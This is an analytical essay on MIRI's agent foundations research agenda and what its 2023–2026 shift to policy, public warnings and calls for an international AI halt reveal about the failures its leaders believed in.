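His change of mind also does not mean that MIRI asked the right questions. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo describes the principles of agency as "scale-free" and thinks evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical work on alignment. Someone could accept this and still think MIRI spent too much time on logic.

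### What does the success of deep learning count for?

Developers have since built very capable AI agents with deep learning, without waiting for a theory of ideal agents. This does not directly refute MIRI's agenda, because MIRI thought people needed such a theory to align an AI, not to build one. Soares told the 2016 reviewers that he did not disagree with them about how likely people were to understand the first smarter-than-human systems well. He thought they disagreed about how hard it is to align an AI without that understanding, and about how easily basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

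Soares was more hopeful than the reviewers that the field could switch to a different kind of AI, but the evidence since then counts against him. He had in mind a change as large as the one from expert systems, which follow rules written by people, to deep learning. No such change happened, and MIRI's own attempt to replace gradient descent largely failed. Very few people tried, so we can't conclude that it was impossible. But an agenda whose benefits depend partly on changing how the whole field builds AI is less promising if a small group can't cause that change.

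The success of deep learning should also lower Dewey's 10 per cent, because much of his remaining hope that the theory would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017. If developers reach transformative AI through deep learning by 2036, they will do so in the circumstances in which Open Philanthropy's advisers expected the least from MIRI's work.

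The evidence is more mixed on how hard alignment is without a theory. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but this improvement has not been enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, another essay from 2026, argues that some older worries do not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and guesses that alignment work is about 10 to 20 per cent done. Its author still does not expect the work to be finished in time.

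Both accounts fit Dewey's view that people could make real progress by training AI on human examples and feedback. They are weaker evidence against MIRI, because its leaders already expected good results from systems too weak to be very dangerous. So deep learning has reduced the agenda's chances of being used more than it has weakened the argument that people need to understand what they are building.

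### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

The people who know agent foundations best still disagree about its value. In the discussion of *What just happened* in August 2026, an early contributor wrote that the field has little connection to aligning the AIs that developers are building now. The contributor loved the subject but considered it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter had the impression that not much had come out of it.

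The early contributor had worked out the main result behind a paper that uses Löb's theorem, the source of the agenda's self-trust problem, to show how programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. By 2016, Soares could cite an answer to whether realistic agents that are not identical can cooperate in a single round without being open to exploitation. The research made progress on some of the 2014 agenda's questions, but the contributor doubts that the answers are much use for aligning today's AI.

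Defenders in the same discussion replied that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to seriously looking for a physics-like theory of intelligence, while the field had put vastly more effort into deep learning. Ngo still thought agent foundations helps alignment more than it helps people build more powerful AI, though he acknowledged that he had not yet given reasons that would persuade his critics.

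These are a few comments, not a review of the field's recent papers like the one Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016. A new review could test whether the theory can explain or fix a fault in a working AI system, as Dewey suggested in 2017. He proposed starting with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo already faces a form of logical uncertainty because it has to estimate the result of calculations it has no time to finish.

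## What did MIRI's later decisions show about which failure it believed in?

MIRI's later decisions are evidence of what its leaders believed had gone wrong, because each possible belief makes some decisions more likely than others. Outside reviewers can judge whether MIRI's agenda was promising, but not what its leaders believed. From 2023, MIRI moved most of its effort from research to policy and public communication.

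| What the organisation believes failed | What it would probably do next |
|---|---|
| Its agenda | Disown the old questions and warn others off them |
| Its execution | Reorganise and try the same questions again |
| Humanity's ability to solve so hard a problem | Look for abler researchers, or ask everyone to wait until they exist |
| The rest of the field | Recruit people to the neglected problems |
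| The time available | Seek delay, and drop anything slow |
| Society, beyond hope of repair | Not bother to lobby |

These predictions overlap. An organisation in a hurry would give up slow research whether or not the theory behind it was sound, so MIRI's decision to give up most of its own is weak evidence of which failure it believed in. The reasons it gave, and how it treated the people and ideas it left behind, are better evidence.

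### How Bourgon ranked the causes

Bourgon gave MIRI's clearest ranking of causes in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He wrote that the "primary reason" for thinking the situation dire was that humanity understood far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than it would probably need to. He also wrote that researchers, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what was required, and that the field mostly worked on topics outside the core difficulties or in ways that assumed those difficulties away.

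MIRI blamed the difficulty of the problem first and the alignment field's failure second. Bourgon included MIRI when he criticized the lack of progress, but his complaint about working on the wrong topics seems to apply to everyone else.

MIRI had thought alignment was going badly, but it had considered politics even less promising. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had much more hope in a technical answer to the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. It turned to policy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its efforts at public communication had gone moderately well.

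Several events in 2023 led to this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made it more plausible that developers could build a lethal AGI with few or no new algorithms. The public also reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

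These events changed MIRI's view of how much time was left and how people outside the field would respond, but none of them was evidence about whether MIRI's theoretical work was any good.

Bourgon wrote that the new strategy's policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, he wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

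Research remained MIRI's third objective. Bourgon had become more pessimistic that alignment work would succeed in time if policy failed to buy the field more time. This implies that it might succeed if policy did, which is consistent with blaming the deadline. But he also thought the problem was hard. In his written statement to the Senate forum, he called alignment "surprisingly difficult" after more than a decade of research. He hoped that a large effort would eventually solve it, but thought this might plausibly take generations.

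### Did MIRI mistake its own limits for the problem's?

In the online discussion of the update, someone answering for MIRI wrote that they favored government intervention largely because they believed researchers would fail to solve alignment in time. MIRI's policy work therefore depends on its pessimism about alignment research, which some readers thought was overconfident.

One critic, who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, had originally thought it was too confident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. The critic now thought MIRI was probably too confident that alignment was hard, but still supported something like a pause and put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 per cent.

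Another reader's argument suggested that MIRI might have mistaken the failure of its own agenda for the difficulty of the problem. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, even after Einstein published it. When everyone in a field has the wrong concepts, progress can look impossible when it is only hard. The reader worried that MIRI had assumed its own concepts were right and then concluded that further effort was doomed.

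If this is correct, MIRI's leaders could sincerely blame the difficulty of alignment for a failure caused by their own assumptions, and they would act the same way if they were right. Their later decisions can therefore help us establish what MIRI believed, but not whether it was right.

### Thiergart's dissent

The decision to put policy and communication first was not unanimous. Lisa Thiergart, a senior staff member hired to manage MIRI's research, objected in a footnote that Bourgon included in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

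Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help with policy and communication in the short term. In the medium to long term, she thought its greater comparative advantage was research, and she wanted it to hire more people for empirical work. She had in mind research that would support regulation. For example, she considered it a priority for the next one or two years to work out how regulators could use measurements of AI systems scientifically.

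She also disagreed about the audience. MIRI planned to reach the public, largely with philosophical arguments, but she wanted technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI labs. She expected more from changing their minds and building agreement among academics than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

Thiergart wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators, though she did not defend the old agenda as a route to aligned AI. She probably would not have proposed such frameworks if she had thought the earlier work worthless. Her objection concerned what MIRI was good at and who would listen to it. She had much the same facts as Bourgon but reached a different conclusion, so the failure of MIRI's earlier research did not by itself make the turn to public communication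 inevitable.

MIRI did adopt part of what she wanted. In 2024 it set up a technical governance team, which studies questions such as how governments could monitor the computing power that developers use.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it. In January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. In April, MIRI told newsletter readers that it still supported various technical research programmes.

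Two months later, MIRI announced in its June newsletter that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue its work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. According to the newsletter, AI had advanced so quickly that they had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

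The newsletter called the team's work stellar and a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial challenges. Employers usually praise people who are leaving, so this is weak evidence of what MIRI thought of the agenda. The stated reason is better evidence, because MIRI could have thanked the researchers and still said their questions had turned out to be the wrong ones.

Abram Demski, who had defended the agenda against Ngo's criticism, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. By early August he had been out of work for a little over a month, had not found funding, and had opened an account where readers could pay for his research directly. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on applying for grants and looking for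 work.

Demski planned to keep working on agent foundations. His main project was still the self-trust problem from the 2014 agenda, which he treated as part of the wider question of when one intelligence can trust another, including when people can justifiably trust an AI. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that continuing roughly this work seemed better than switching to something else. Those at MIRI would have been unlikely to say so if its staff generally thought the agenda unsound.

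But Demski thought MIRI had carried out some of its research badly. Working in great secrecy had left him feeling "somewhat burned-out". There was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen if researchers got a good enough result, but it was unclear, at least to him, what. He also thought secrecy slowed research significantly by removing the feedback that public work gets. Soares had expected the opposite in 2018. MIRI's announcement mentioned none of this. Demski's experience is some evidence that MIRI failed in execution, and it comes from a researcher who still believed in the questions.

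### Why close a team whose work a halt would make useful?

MIRI wants governments to halt frontier AI for a very long time. A halt that long would give slow theoretical research enough time, and experienced agent foundations researchers are hard to replace. So if MIRI blamed only a lack of time, one might have expected it to keep its agent foundations team together.

Such an organisation could still have good reason to close it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long halt has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment during a halt and no chance without one. A research team that raises the 50 per cent chance to 51 per cent adds only 0.05 percentage points to humanity's overall chance. A campaign that raises the chance of a halt from 5 to 6 per cent adds 0.5 points, ten times as much. But once governments had agreed to the halt, the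 same research team would add a full point.

On these numbers, MIRI should campaign now but also look for a cheap way to preserve the team. It considered one such option, in which the researchers would have become an independent group under its fiscal sponsorship. MIRI would have received and handled donations given only for that group. It also considered giving the team a different focus. It rejected both ideas and explained only that parting ways made the most sense.

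MIRI's decision not to sponsor the researchers is the part of the record that a shortage of time alone explains least well. Sponsorship might have taken too much of the managers' attention, or MIRI might have expected the researchers to do just as well elsewhere. Soares and Yudkowsky also wanted people to enhance their own intelligence before attempting alignment, which would make today's team matter less even if AI development were halted. A quiet loss of faith in the agenda would also explain the decision, but MIRI's public statements don't directly support that.

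The wish for enhanced researchers has not had much effect on what MIRI does, either. In the discussion of the January update, readers asked why MIRI wasn't investing heavily in human enhancement. One pointed to gene-editing proposals that were ready to begin but lacked funders. Someone replied that it seemed pretty unlikely that MIRI should do such work itself rather than encourage others to do it. MIRI could believe that humanity needs cleverer researchers and still think others are better placed to produce them.

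### What MIRI has said since

At the end of 2024, MIRI told supporters that its own alignment research and the larger field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now believed an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

The official history on MIRI's website gives the same explanation for 2020. It says that progress was slow at MIRI and in the field, and that MIRI's leaders became pessimistic that either the field or MIRI's existing research directions would produce results in time. It also says that MIRI's efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

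The official history does not mention two of the causes that Soares had allowed for in 2020, bad execution and a flawed theory. A short history has to leave things out, so the omission does not show that MIRI rejects those causes. But MIRI now attributes its failure to slow progress without explaining how it ruled out the others, and a reader who relied on this history alone for the events of 2020 would not know that MIRI had ever doubted the theory.

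MIRI kept the central premise of its old research, that people need a much better understanding of superintelligent systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that everyone would die if anybody built superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. MIRI repeated the condition in May 2026, when it wrote that catastrophe was the most likely result of building superhuman AI "using present methods". MIRI no longer expects its own research to supply that better understanding soon, though.

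That is hard to reconcile with a general admission that its agenda failed. A researcher who decides that a theory of ideal agents was irrelevant would normally also worry less about building AI without one. But MIRI could be right that people need to understand intelligence better and wrong about which questions would have helped. In its recent statements, MIRI maintains that this understanding is needed but says much less about whether studying logic and decision theory was the best way to get it.

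In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research and its newer work as raising an alarm. It still supported a small amount of alignment research in-house. By autumn 2026, MIRI was putting more emphasis on the alarm. Aaron Scher, of its technical governance team, wrote a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. It opened by saying that MIRI had warned about extinction for over two decades and that the policy world had only recently become aware of the danger. This is accurate, but presenting its past as two decades of warnings leaves MIRI with less failed research to account for.

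### Seeking delay

MIRI has sought delay in almost everything it has done since 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposed that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed without risks such as extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. Countries would keep access to current, safe systems. MIRI's governance team also compared four ways the world might respond to AI on track to surpass people. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

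MIRI has also been quick to use other people's statements. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, MIRI urged its readers to ask their political representatives for an international halt.

MIRI's wish for delay fits its views on timing. In *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Its research scientists expected an unprecedented catastrophe if developers built such AI this decade.

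But MIRI wants an indefinite halt, not just a few more years. Soares explained why in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* ("If I am right, there will be no survivors", 2026). He compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans in their laboratory, which are useful but don't make the potion of immortality work. He thought today's AIs were safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. The magazine's reporter wrote that the book marked the point at which Soares gave up on the technical route after a decade of trying.

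Soares compared other people's safety teams to alchemists, which puts the fault in the state of knowledge rather than in laziness or a lack of time. More years of the same work would not have helped the alchemists. MIRI's critics could just as easily apply the comparison to MIRI.

### Would anyone lobby a hopeless society?

In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news service for the public, which it probably would not have done if it thought society was beyond help. The service also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that people who don't worry about extinction will start to read its views on long-term risks. MIRI published an article in The Hill, an American political newspaper, calling for a halt, and its staff debated and gave interviews. As a charity, MIRI faces legal limits on some kinds of political work, so it also works closely with organisations that are freer to campaign.

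Soares no longer talks as if politics were hopeless. He told Exame that the United States and China could treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between the two would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone. He doubted there were decades left to negotiate, but pointed out that international agreements often come quickly in a crisis.

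In October 2026 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He also said he did not think extinction was inevitable. The figure alone doesn't show how much hope he has, because it could mean 55 per cent or 99.

Lobbying is also compatible with very little hope, since Bourgon had recommended policy only as the least bad of several poor options. The timing of MIRI's change of course is stronger evidence. MIRI had expected politicians and the public to respond badly, and it moved its effort towards them after they responded better than it expected in 2023. So its leaders had thought society was inadequate but not that it was incapable of change, and their opinion of it improved while their opinion of alignment research got worse.

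### Money, staff and a talent for publicity

A lack of money did not force MIRI to change strategy and part with the few theorists on its agent foundations team in 2024. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had let it go years without a fundraiser, and it expected to hold $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024.

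The change of strategy made MIRI's income less certain. MIRI did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would pay for communication and policy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the case for it was simpler and less technical, but warned that it might be harder. In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

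Staffing is a better explanation. MIRI had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020, and in 2024 it was recruiting for communication and governance. The theorists had therefore become a small group whose work had little to do with their colleagues', and MIRI might have let them go even if it admired their research.

MIRI was also good at publicity. Its attempt to replace gradient descent had produced almost no publicly visible results, while a single magazine article had reached a very large audience. In its appeal to donors at the end of 2024, MIRI cited its record of spreading its ideas. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's real strength, but a group that has had more success with persuasion than with research has a reason to do more persuading, whatever caused the research to fail.
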